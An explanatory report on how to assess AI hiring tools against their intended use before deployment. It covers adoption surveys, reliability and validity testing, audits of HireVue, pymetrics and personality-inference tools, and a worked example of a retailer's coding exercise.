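# Assessing AI systems against their intended use before deployment in hiring and other high-stakes decisions

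## What does it mean to assess an AI system against its intended use?

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) software to read résumés, score tests and recorded interviews, and recommend which applicants a recruiter should look at. Assessing such a system against its intended use means checking whether it does what its maker or buyer says it does, for the jobs it will help to fill and the people who will apply for them. This check is a pre-deployment assessment if it follows a set structure and happens before the system processes any real applications. Hospitals and lenders need the same kind of assessment for software that helps decide on treatment or credit. One difficulty in both hiring and lending is that the organisation seldom finds out how the people it turned away would have done.

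### Where AI enters the hiring process

Hiring usually starts with advertising a vacancy, moves through sourcing (looking for suitable people who have not applied), screening, testing and interviewing, and ends with an offer. AI tools exist for each step, and their possible effects on an applicant differ greatly.

A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language, may draft the job advertisement. The advertising systems of job sites and social networks then choose who sees it, and sourcing tools search online profiles for people who fit the employer's description. The most common uses in recruiting are writing job postings, screening and matching résumés, and scheduling interviews, according to *AI HR 2026* by the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), an American association for human resources (HR) professionals. A résumé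 screener can end an application, a more serious harm than the annoyance scheduling software can cause.

The simplest screeners apply a fixed rule, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, does not count the result as a decision, because the software weighs nothing about the candidate (*Key findings*, a chapter of *Recruitment rewired*, 2026). Other screeners score a résumé for skills and experience, or predict how likely the candidate is to get through the employer's selection process. With the newest kind, the employer gives the job description and the résumé to a language model, in either a specialist product or an ordinary chatbot, and asks for a score or a verdict. Salim (2026) reports on a survey by Singapore's employers' federation in *Nearly half of S’pore employers who use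 AI in HR do so*, and writes that larger firms tend to adopt HR products such as Workday, while smaller ones rely more on ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot.

Tests come next, and some of them are games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained four years of records from pymetrics, a vendor of game-based tests, and describe how its system worked. The employer picked at least 50 of its current employees in the role, and a machine-learning model learned to distinguish how they played the games from how random people in the vendor's database played. Each applicant then played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and planning ability. The model turned the applicant's play into a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 produced the output "recommend" and scores below it "do not recommend", and the employer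 decided what to do next. The model therefore measured resemblance to current employees, and separate evidence is needed to show that people who resemble them do the job well.

At the interview stage, applicants may record answers to set questions for software to score, or talk to an AI interviewer. *When the computer says no*, a commentary on the ICO report by the law firm Blake Morgan, notes that AI evaluates interview answers "in some cases". The use of AI in interviews may be growing, a trend that Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) links to the large number of applications that candidates now produce with AI. AI is less common at the offer stage, though 26% in the Singapore survey reported using it in decisions about pay.

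### How many employers use these tools

Estimates range from about a quarter of employers to more than nine in ten. Much of the spread comes from differences in who was asking, whom they asked, and what they asked about.

SHRM surveyed its own panel of HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. 27% said their organisation used AI in recruiting, and 39% said it used AI somewhere in HR, rising to 60% at organisations with at least 5,000 employees. SHRM gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. It did not weight the answers, so the figures are a better guide to its panel than to American employers.

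A far larger survey by the US Census Bureau covers AI use across business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses its responses from about 117,000 businesses, a response rate of around 10%. It reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. HR is one of the 15 functions on the questionnaire (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*), so the share of firms that knowingly use AI in hiring can be no higher than 18%. SHRM's 27% does not really contradict this, because firms that employ an HR professional are already larger than most.

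Figures from elsewhere are rougher. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU enterprises used AI for any purpose in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). In Singapore, 740 of 1,000 employers polled in June and July 2026 used AI in HR, and 49% used it for recruitment. If the 49% is a share of the 740, as in the headline of Salim's article, then about 36% of all employers polled used AI for recruitment.

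Companies that sell hiring or résumé products report much higher AI use. Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), from a vendor of interview software, reports that 77% of HR teams use AI weekly or daily, based on a survey of over 3,100 hiring managers. *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by MyPerfectResume, a résumé-building service. Bommasani and colleagues also repeat a common claim that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, but they cite it from another study and did not measure it. If a survey question is broad enough, a manager who has once used a chatbot to edit a job advertisement can truthfully answer yes.

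The vendors also disagree about how often AI rejects applicants without human review, the issue that matters most to applicants. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of hiring managers say AI automatically rejects applicants before a person reviews them. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that in a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, another résumé service, only 6% say AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Another 19% in that survey say AI screens out some candidates under rules that people have set, but even the combined share is well below 65%. Neither survey's number deserves much trust. SHRM's figures are the safer guide for the United States, though an applicant's chance of encountering such a tool is higher than the share of employers that have one, because large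 employers use more AI and receive more applications.

### Intended use, and the system that needs testing

A system's intended use is the task, users, affected people, setting and conditions for which its provider offers it or its deployer adopts it. The provider builds or sells the system, and the deployer, usually the employer in hiring, uses it. The two can have different uses in mind. The ICO notes in the *Introduction* to its report that developers may design a tool to support a recruiter's decision, but that employers sometimes let the tool make the decision instead. The mismatch can be wider with a general chatbot, since the employer may be the only party who thought of using it to screen résumés.

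An assessment should test the configured system, which includes the model, its prompts, rules, thresholds, data handling, permissions and place in the workflow. Two customers of the same vendor can run quite different systems. Each pymetrics client chose which employees its model was trained on, and although the standard output had two categories, some clients preferred three colours or five tiers. If the system uses a language model, adding one line about employment gaps to the prompt could reorder the whole list of candidates.

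Place in the workflow sounds like the dullest item there, and it can decide the matter. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a post, 100 of them would do it well, and a résumé ranker puts 80 of those 100 in its top half. One recruiter uses the ranking to choose a reading order and reads everything. The 20 good applicants in the bottom half wait longer, and that is all. Another employer rejects the bottom half unread, and all 20 are gone. The model is the same and so is its accuracy. It is fit for sorting and, for an employer who cares about losing a fifth of the good applicants, unfit for rejecting. (A recruiter who starts at the top and stops once the shortlist is full is closer to the second employer than she may think.)

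Employers use the same tool both to inform human decisions and to make automated ones. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, describes a process in which a hiring manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, may review some of the candidates the tool marks amber, and rubber-stamps the rejection of those it marks red. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated decisions, even if a person clicks the button. In 2025 it contacted 37 employers that it thought likely to be using automated tools. Most considered it unlikely that they were making automated decisions in the legal sense, but after looking at what they did, the ICO concluded that 16 of them probably were. The 37 were not a random sample, but the findings show that an assessor has to check an employer's own description of how it uses a tool.

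### Two kinds of error, one of them hard to see

A screening tool makes a false acceptance when it passes someone who would do the job badly, and a false rejection when it turns away someone who would have done it well. Raising the passing score reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and lowering it does the opposite.

Employers notice false acceptances because the candidate does badly at interview or in the job. A false rejection leaves almost no evidence, because the person never does the work and there is no performance to compare with the score. In the ICO's example, human attention also goes to the candidates the tool scored highly. An employer who adjusts the threshold by experience will therefore mostly see reasons to raise it.

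The same gap weakens much of the praise for these tools. Employers told the ICO that automated recruitment brought candidates who performed better in the final stages, and improved retention because the tool had filtered for the "right" people at the start. That may well be true, but it only describes people who passed, and a tool that rejected half the good applicants could produce the same reports. To learn more, an employer would have to let some low scorers through and see how they do, which takes money and interview time. Many employers do not measure even the easy things. In SHRM's survey, 56% of HR professionals said their organisations do not formally measure the success of their AI investments at all.

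### Four activities that people confuse

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. A high score for extracting job titles and dates from résumés shows that a model can read a résumé, but it is little evidence of whether the model picks good nurses, because the benchmark doesn't include a vacancy or people applying for it.

An assessment before use tests the configured system for its intended purpose. In hiring, it checks whether the scores predict performance in the specific job (validity), whether the same application gets the same score twice (reliability), and whether the tool passes a substantially smaller share of one group than of another (adverse impact).

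In an impact assessment, an organisation works out whom the system could harm, what rights are at stake and what safeguards it will provide. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) places this assessment at the beginning of development, and it may take the form of a questionnaire. When the ICO asked employers for their records, it received several kinds of such documents, including data protection impact assessments. These documents can be thorough and still contain no evidence that a low score is related to poor job performance.

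Once the system is live, the employer monitors scores, the share of applicants who pass, complaints and, where it can, the later performance of those it hired. Monitoring picks up things that no earlier test could, such as a change in who applies.

The word "audit" is used for different kinds of examination. Hadley reserves it for independent ones and uses "assessment" for those that an organisation runs on itself or commissions for its own benefit, but also mentions the internal audits that banks have long performed with their own staff. It is therefore worth asking who carried out an audit and what they examined.

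### Why check before use

Hiring is a bad place for an employer to switch on an AI tool, watch it and fix what breaks, because false rejections and other mistakes are slow to surface and hard to correct.

An AI system can also do damage on a larger scale than a biased or careless recruiter, who handles one pile of applications at a time. The pymetrics records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, with an average of 2,404 per position, and the tool did not recommend 41.8% of them. Bommasani and colleagues treat that outcome as a rejection because staff could not read so many applications by hand. Where there are fewer to read, earlier research they cite found that applicants in the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. Applying elsewhere did not always help, since some models served several companies. Of the people who applied to ten positions,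 4% got "do not recommend" from all ten, more than chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance, so it is unknown how many of these people would have been good hires. Applicants still face heavy screening at the early stages, and The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) attributes the vast majority of rejections to AI filtering.

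A rejection is also hard to undo. By the time anyone finds a fault, someone else has the job, and the employer can at best invite the rejected applicant to apply for the next opening. Pymetrics kept applicants' gameplay data and reused it for any application within the next 330 days, so a result could affect later applications too.

The people with the best reason to complain often do not know it. The ICO found that employers need to do more to tell candidates about automated decisions. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 requires companies to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Even an applicant who gets such a notice sees only her own outcome and cannot tell a false rejection from a fair one.

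## How is a stated purpose turned into claims that can be tested?

A vendor may promise that its software "finds the best backend engineers" (the people who write the part of a program that runs on servers). Nobody can test that promise as it stands, because "best" could mean quick, careful or good at explaining things to colleagues, and "finds" could mean ranking applications or rejecting most of them. Before running any test, an assessor has to break the promise into claims that evidence could contradict, since a vague claim will pass almost any study.

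In an invented example, an online retailer gets 600 applications for each backend vacancy. A vendor offers it a tool that gives applicants an hour to repair a small broken service, then has a language model grade their code from 0 to 100. The retailer would interview everyone who scores at least 60.

### From the job to the claims

The assessor starts by analyzing the job, before considering the software. Job analysis means interviewing and watching people who do the work, listing their tasks, and asking how often each task comes up and how much damage a mistake does. The retailer might learn that its engineers rarely invent an algorithm but spend days tracing faults in code that someone else wrote. A bank advertising the same job title might learn something different. HireVue (2021), which sells interview software, says its job analysis identifies what success takes "in a particular role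 at a particular company". A buyer can reasonably ask any vendor which role and company its job analysis covered.

The task list points to a construct, a quality that the vendor claims to measure but that nobody can observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish the construct from its operationalisation, the procedure that produces a number for it. They argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the two. In one of their examples, American healthcare organisations use a kind of model to pick patients for extra care. The construct was need, and the operationalisation was predicted cost. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients one such model picked were Black. Even perfect predictions of cost would have understated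 Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients.

"Backend engineering ability" is too vague to be a useful construct. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe four levels of measurement, borrowed from political science. The first is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a term. The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition tied to things that can be observed. That definition is used to design the instruments, the third level, which produce the measurements, the fourth. Wallach and colleagues say machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument, which makes it unclear exactly what the instrument measures. The retailer might define the ability as "finding and repairing faults in an existing service without breaking what depends on it". An engineer who could never inspect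 the model can still object that this definition leaves out explaining the fault to colleagues.

Next come the indicators, the observable signs of the construct. Here they could be whether the repaired code passes a set of hidden tests and whether it keeps every customer's order. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement as the true value plus an error, which for this exercise gives

x = θ + ε

where x is the score, θ the applicant's skill and ε the error on that occasion. If the errors are random and average zero, the mean of many attempts gets close to θ. But suppose that applicants who have practised this style of exercise gain ten points. The score is then x = θ + 10p + ε, with p equal to 1 for those who have practised and 0 for everyone else, and no amount of repetition removes the ten points. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as graders, links random error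 to reliability and systematic error to validity. The retailer's tool could have both problems, since its grader is a language model.

The assessor then writes down the decision that the score will inform. Using scores to rank 600 applications requires different evidence from using the same scores to refuse an interview to anyone who scores below 60. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a badly placed threshold can make a claim invalid even if the measurement behind it is perfect.

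The claims also need to specify who the applicants are and the conditions they work under, including whether they are graduates or have ten years' experience, whether they work in English, and whether they may use an AI coding assistant, as the retailer's own engineers do. According to Wallach and colleagues, evidence that an instrument is valid in one context does not automatically carry over to another, so someone has to examine it again for each new context. The retailer would therefore learn little about experienced engineers who use assistants from a vendor's study of graduates who worked without them.

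Excluded uses follow from the same list. The retailer would rule out using the score for data scientists, for promotions or for pay, and would not give the exercise to blind applicants who use a screen reader until someone had tried it with them. Tools drift into new uses easily, and a written exclusion at least makes the drift visible. (The EU's AI Act also takes a system's "intended purpose" from what its provider writes about it.)

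The last step is to set pass criteria, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, an employer that has already paid for a tool will be inclined to accept 4% of verdicts changing if that is what the test shows. Wallach and colleagues say there is no definitive answer to how valid is valid enough, though they want a higher standard where the stakes are high. The numbers below are the invented retailer's choices, and another employer could defend different ones.

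| Claim | Evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise covers the work that matters in this job | Five of the retailer's engineers match each graded item to the task list | An essential task has no item, or over a fifth of the points go to work they never do |
| The score reflects skill at finding and repairing faults | Two senior engineers grade 100 submissions without seeing the tool's scores | The tool differs from the engineers by more than they differ from each other, or gives extra points for long comments on equally good code |
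| The same submission gets the same result | The assessor runs 200 submissions three times each | More than 4 of the 200 cross the pass mark between runs |
| Higher scorers do the job better, and the score predicts this better than the present résumé sift | A comparison of both with job performance | The score has no relation to performance, or the sift predicts it equally well |
| Few good engineers score below 60 | Interviewers who do not know the scores meet 50 random applicants from below the mark | More than 5 of the 50 pass the interview |
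| The tool passes men and women, and each ethnic group, at similar rates | Pass rates in a trial where the scores affect nobody | One group's pass rate is under 80% of the highest group's, by more than chance would explain |

The fifth row is less strict than it looks. If 500 of the 600 applicants score below 60, five passes in a sample of 50 suggest that the tool would turn away about 50 good engineers for every vacancy. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 15 to 110. A retailer with one post to fill might accept that, but it should know these figures before it does.

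An assessor can find missing rows by going through the seven aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach list. The first row of the table covers content validity, or coverage of the construct. The second covers convergent validity (agreement with other good measures of the same thing) and discriminant validity (no relation to things that should be irrelevant). The fourth covers predictive validity, which needs its own validation study. Face validity is only whether the scores look plausible. Some American school districts used a model that rated one experienced teacher 6 out of 100 and then 96 a year later. Those scores fail that check and suggest poor reliability too. Hypothesis validity is whether the scores agree with what people already know, for instance that engineers with five years' experience usually outperform those fresh from a course. Consequential validity covers what happens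 once people act on the scores; for example, the retailer's applicants might start rehearsing the exercise and stop learning the trade.

Some of these claims need much more evidence than others. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which can't, and argue that the burden of proof grows with the distance between the measurement and the claim. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, it takes little more evidence to claim that it can do textbook linear algebra, but a great deal more to claim that it reasons like a human expert. The claim "repairs our broken service in an hour" is close to what the retailer's tool measures, while "is one of the best engineers" is much further from it and so needs more evidence.

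Following earlier work on educational testing, Salaudeen and colleagues also accept that a score which reliably predicts an outcome may be valid for that use even if nobody agrees on what construct it measures. The retailer could then skip the first two rows if the results for the fourth were good. This is reasonable when there is strong evidence that the score predicts the outcome. In hiring that evidence is often weak, because employers see the performance only of people they hired. A correlation that nobody can explain may also disappear when the applicants or the job change.

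### Is the purpose itself well founded?

A tool can do what its maker intended and still be useless if the intention rests on a false idea about people. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) designed a seven-column matrix to make such ideas explicit. They used public information to fill it in for four products, including the game-based test pymetrics and Humantic, which infers personality from a résumé and LinkedIn and Twitter profiles.

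HireVue's video interviews are a good test case for the matrix. The Washington Post's *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019) describes how they worked. An applicant answered about six questions on camera in half an hour, which could yield up to 500,000 data points. Facial movements could make up 29% of the score, and the rest came from words and voice. The employer's current staff, from the best performers to the worst, took the same interview, and HireVue trained the system by matching their responses with records such as sales against quota. The system placed applicants in a high, medium or low tier and rated them on traits such as "conscientiousness & responsibility" and "personal stability".

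| Column | What the assessor finds out | HireVue's video assessment in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring system | Which product this is | Video interview with automated scoring |
| Funnel stage | Whether it serves sourcing, screening, interviewing or selection | Screening, through a recorded interview |
| Goal | What the employer should get from it | Tiers of applicants by "likelihood of success" |
| Data | What goes into training, testing and use | Words, voice and facial movements; staff interviews and performance records |
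| Function | How it turns data into a result, and what it optimises | Compares applicants with staff who performed well |
| Assumption | Why the data should bear on the goal | Speech and expression on camera reflect how someone will work |
| Epistemological roots | Where that assumption comes from, and what its critics have found | Personality psychology, and attempts to read character from faces and voices |

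Sloane and colleagues say that existing audits may cover goal, data and function but generally neglect the other matters. The funnel stage is important because each tool receives only the people earlier tools let through. If advertising software shows a vacancy mostly to men, an unbiased résumé ranker used later cannot consider the women who never saw it.

Evaluators can often turn an assumption into a test. Vendors of personality tools assume that personality is stable, so the same person should get the same profile whether she submits her CV as a PDF or a Word file. Sloane and colleagues report that Rhea and others audited several hiring tools on this principle. Outsiders can easily run this check because it requires no access to the model.

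The last column is the most contentious. For pymetrics, Sloane and colleagues entered "eugenics", on the grounds that the games presuppose innate abilities that a test can reveal. That association does not prove that a game score fails to predict job performance, and an employer with good validation data could reasonably disregard it. The column is more useful as a prompt to read the existing research before paying for a trial. The research on facial expressions would have been discouraging. The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led a review of more than 1,000 papers on the subject, told the Post that software had become good at detecting a frown but remained poor at interpreting it. People also scowl when they are concentrating, she said.

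### How HireVue came to drop facial analysis

HireVue launched its AI assessments in 2014, and by 2019 they had analysed over a million job seekers. That year the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021, according to SHRM's *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*.

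HireVue's stated reason was that the software had become better at analysing language, so analysing faces no longer added much. Its *Industry leadership* reports that, for most jobs, visual analysis correlates far less with job performance than other elements do. The company told SHRM that facial movements did correlate with performance in certain customer-facing roles, but that most of the time it did not need them.

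How could something worth up to 29% of a score add so little? HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often "align closely", so the face mostly repeated the words. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose wording has a correlation of 0.30 with job performance (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), facial movement has 0.20, and the two correlate at 0.60 with each other. Wording alone explains 0.30², or 9%, of the variation in performance. Facial movement alone explains 4%, which looks worth having. Added to wording, however, it contributes only

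(0.20 − 0.30 × 0.60)² ÷ (1 − 0.60²) ≈ 0.0006

or 0.06 percentage points. A vendor can check for this before launch by removing an indicator and seeing whether prediction gets worse.

The evidence is HireVue's own internal research, but it is fairly believable on this point because the company was admitting that a prominent feature did little. Low validity was also only part of the reason HireVue dropped facial analysis. "It was adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern," chief executive Kevin Parker said in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). The company changed its indicators more than its constructs. Its software still reported "dependability", "emotional intelligence" and "cognitive ability", but now from words and speech. Merve Hickok, an AI ethics specialist whom SHRM interviewed, rejected the idea that intonation or word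 choice has any credible causal link with success at work. Parker replied that the software mainly assessed the content of the answers. That is a different assumption and easier to defend, but it needs its own evidence.

### When policy assumes that the system works

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that public debate about such tools should start with whether they work at all, though it tends to start with bias or privacy. According to the paper, ethics guidelines, policy proposals and even AI's critics warn about what a system will do and assume that it can do it. In hiring, one of the paper's examples, audits focus on whether each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. They rarely mention validation, so a tool that picked applicants by lottery would usually pass.

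To show how systems fail, they worked through 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in a public database of AI incidents and sorted the failures into four families:

- **Impossible tasks**, where no plausible link exists between the data and the target, or where the necessary data do not exist.
- **Engineering failures**, such as faulty training data or a missing safeguard.
- **Failures after deployment**, when conditions change or people use the system in ways its designers did not expect.
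- **Communication failures**, including exaggerated sales claims.

They call "fitness for a product's intended use" a useful but incomplete definition of a working product, because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's specification is also not enough, because the vendor may have specified the wrong thing. Assessors therefore have a good reason to do the job analysis before reading the vendor's product description.

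The 283 cases cannot show how often AI fails, because Raji and colleagues selected cases in which a failure of the technology caused harm. The cases also predate today's language models, which read résumés and code far better than the software of 2021. Better models help with engineering failures, but not with tasks whose inputs lack the necessary information. If a face holds no information about honesty, a stronger model still cannot judge honesty from it.

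Checking first whether a tool works also has a legal advantage. Raji and colleagues note that under American disparate impact law, a selection tool must predict the desired outcome adequately before anyone considers whether it discriminates too much. Under warranty law, sellers who know a buyer's particular purpose can be liable if the product does not suit it.

### Compared with what?

Defenders of these tools argue that human recruiters are worse. Loren Larsen, then HireVue's chief technology officer, told the Post that recruiters reject people over their shoes or how they tucked in their shirts, and called the human mind the "ultimate black box". The argument has force because an employer has to choose somehow, and a weak predictor that beats a tired recruiter skimming 600 résumés is an improvement. It fits better with Jacobs and Wallach, who treat validity as a matter of degree, than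 with Raji and colleagues, who write as if a product either works or does not belong on the market. But the argument depends on a trial comparing the tools with recruiters, and Larsen cited none.

The retailer could run such a trial. Its recruiter and the tool each choose 60 people from the same 600, without seeing the other's choices. Suppose 30 people are on both lists. They can't help show which method is better, so the retailer compares the 30 people only the tool chose with the 30 only the recruiter chose. It interviews all 90, and the interviewers do not know who chose whom. If 15 of the tool's 30 pass and 9 of the recruiter's 30 do, the tool is ahead, though chance could easily produce that gap. The same proportions over five vacancies would be convincing evidence that the tool chooses better.

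Interviewers may share the recruiter's tastes, however, which would bias the result against the tool. So the retailer should also compare how well the people it hires from each group do the job. It should interview a few applicants whom both methods rejected, too, since both may be missing the same good people.

A fair trial also needs a third method for comparison, in which trained staff ask every applicant the same questions and mark the answers against a guide. Parker told SHRM that the main value of HireVue's technology was that it could hold structured interviews quickly and on a massive scale. If the trained staff choose as well as the software does, the employer is paying for speed, and the vendor should market the software on that basis.

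## Does the score predict how well people do the job?

A hiring score is useful if people who score higher go on to do the job better. Personnel psychologists, who study how organisations choose staff, tested this long before anyone sold AI for hiring, and their methods work just as well on software. They check reliability first, because a score that varies at random cannot predict anything.

### How steady the score is

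A reliable tool gives the same application the same score twice. In the equation x = θ + ε (score equals skill plus error), reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in skill:

reliability = variance of θ ÷ variance of x

An assessor estimates reliability by scoring the same people twice and correlating the results. The two scorings might be a month apart, use two versions of the exercise or come from two graders, depending on which difference should not affect the score. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, cite the usual standards from the psychologists Nunnally and Bernstein. A reliability of 0.80 is enough for comparing groups, but for decisions about individuals the minimum is 0.90 and the desirable level is 0.95.

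Reliability matters for people near a pass mark. Suppose the online retailer's scores for backend engineers have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the pass mark is 60. An engineer whose skill merits a 65 will fail by chance about 7% of the time if the reliability is 0.95, and about 26% if it is 0.72. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff and colleagues, 2024) reports an average reliability of 0.72 for software that scores recorded interviews. Some of that instability may come from the applicants, who can give different answers when they interview again.

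Random error in the score also limits how well it can predict:

observed correlation = correlation for skill itself × √reliability

If skill correlates at 0.40 with job performance and the score has a reliability of 0.50, the score will correlate at only 0.28.

A consistent score can still be worthless. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist and one of Rhea's co-authors, found that automated phone-interview software produced "English competency" scores for a candidate who spoke only German or Chinese. The software could have given the same score every time and passed any test of reliability. A grader that gave everybody a 4 would also be perfectly repeatable, but its scores wouldn't distinguish between candidates. Language models can have a similar problem. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, a 2026 study of nine models scoring answers to behavioural interview questions, found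 that they used a five-point scale roughly as if it had two points.

### An audit of two personality tools

Humantic AI and Crystal inferred an applicant's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Rhea and colleagues bought subscriptions to both and tested them between November 2020 and September 2021. They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, of whom 89 supplied résumés and 92 supplied LinkedIn addresses. Then they changed one thing at a time, such as the file format, and correlated the scores from before the change with those from after it.

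Both products scored people on DiSC, a model with four traits, including "dominance" and "steadiness". The DiSC website advises against using DiSC to screen applicants. Humantic AI also scored the Big Five, which psychologists have studied much more. The table gives the range of correlations across traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the same résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
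| Source: résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé, scored again a month later | Identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile, scored again 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Crystal's scores depended on whether the résumé was a PDF or plain text. Two people scored about 30 for "steadiness" from the plain text and about 60 from the PDF, while for another two the PDF score was about half the plain-text score. Humantic AI handled different file formats well, but if a résumé contained a LinkedIn address, the software took its information from LinkedIn instead. It then permanently tied that profile to the email address on the résumé, so a blank page with the same email address got the same personality scores.

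The change of source matters most to an employer because both products let recruiters rank people scored from résumés against people scored from LinkedIn. Humantic AI's figures for this are imprecise, since they come from only the 27 people whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn, but they are still far below 0.90. The long-term figures are easier to excuse because people update their profiles, though less so when the vendor sells personality as a stable trait.

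Rhea and colleagues did not compare any score with hiring outcomes, and they did not test the "match scores" that employers could use to rank candidates. Low reliability is still enough by itself to disqualify the tools for high-stakes use. Neither company disclosed when it updated its models, so the results cannot show how either product behaves today. The subscriptions cost about $3,000 in total and the audit code is public, so a buyer can cheaply repeat the test on the current version.

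### Content, construct and criterion evidence

Once a score is steady enough, the assessor can ask whether it is valid. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, lists the three kinds of evidence that personnel psychologists use to judge validity and notes that the right mix depends on the intended use.

Content evidence compares what the tool scores with what the job requires. It suits work samples such as the retailer's exercise in repairing a broken service, and a small employer can collect it because it needs no performance data. Machine learning has made such exercises more practical. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, points out that software can now score open-ended answers in job simulations. But an exercise can closely resemble the job while its grader rewards the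 wrong things, such as long comments.

Construct evidence shows whether a score measures the quality it is named after. For the video interviews, Liff and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.66 between measures that should agree and 0.58 between measures that should differ, which is a small gap. *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments* describes a similar pattern in 117 people. A language model scored their written answers for collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking, and the four scores were substantially correlated. Good collaborators may also be good leaders, or the software may mostly measure one general quality, such as fluent writing. A recruiter therefore can't assume that the four scores are four separate pieces of information.

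Criterion evidence is the correlation between the score and something the employer cares about, such as sales, errors or supervisors' ratings. If a vendor promises that its tool will lead to better hires, this is the most direct evidence for that claim and the hardest to collect.

### How a criterion study works

The retailer hires too few backend engineers for a criterion study, but its customer-service centre, which takes on 400 people a year in this example, hires enough.

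The assessor first gives every applicant the new test, while recruiters hire as usual and nobody involved sees the scores. The more people are hired, the more precisely the assessor can estimate the correlation between scores and job performance. A correlation of 0.30 among 400 hires has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.39. Among 50 hires, the interval is about 0.02 to 0.53, so the test could be anything from useless to outstanding.

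The assessor should then choose an outcome measure, before seeing any results. The centre could measure the share of customers' problems that each agent solves on the first call and ask supervisors to rate each agent after six months. Whether agents stay in the job is easier to record, and retention saves the employer money, but a bad agent can stay for years.

After six months the assessor correlates scores with outcomes. If the vendor trained a model on the centre's own data, the assessor must use holdout data, meaning people whose records played no part in the training. A model with several hundred features of people's speech can match the ratings of 50 employees perfectly by luck, but it will do much worse on the next 50. The assessor also cannot keep adjusting the model until the holdout result looks good, because that would turn the holdout data into training data.

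The last step is to compare the test with the existing method. Suppose recruiters' ratings correlate at 0.15 with job performance, test scores for the same people correlate at 0.25 with performance, and the ratings and scores correlate at 0.20 with each other. The best combination of the two correlates at 0.27 with performance. In this case, the test predicts performance better than the recruiters' ratings do, and adding the ratings to the test improves the prediction very little.

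A vendor in a hurry will prefer to test current staff, because the employer already knows how well they perform and the study takes only weeks. But current staff differ from applicants. Many of the worst performers have left, and those who remain have learned things on the job that might raise their scores. They also aren't trying to win a job, so they risk less by answering no when asked whether they find it easy to follow instructions. Liff and colleagues used real applicants partly because, as they note, people who want the job may behave differently in an interview from volunteers. Following new hires takes longer but gives a better answer, provided they took the test as applicants.

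### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

Suppose half of all applicants would succeed in a job, the employer hires the top 10% by score, and the score correlates at 0.3 with performance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the employer can work out in four steps what share of hires would succeed.

1. The top 10% score, on average, 1.755 standard deviations above the mean.
2. Their expected performance is 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53 standard deviations above that of the average applicant.
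3. People with the same score still differ in performance, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954.
4. Since half of applicants would succeed, the line between success and failure is at the average. The typical hire is 0.53 ÷ 0.954 = 0.55 standard deviations above that line, which gives a 71% chance of success.

An exact calculation, which treats each hire's score separately, gives 70.8%. The psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables of such results in 1939, and their entry for this case is 0.71.

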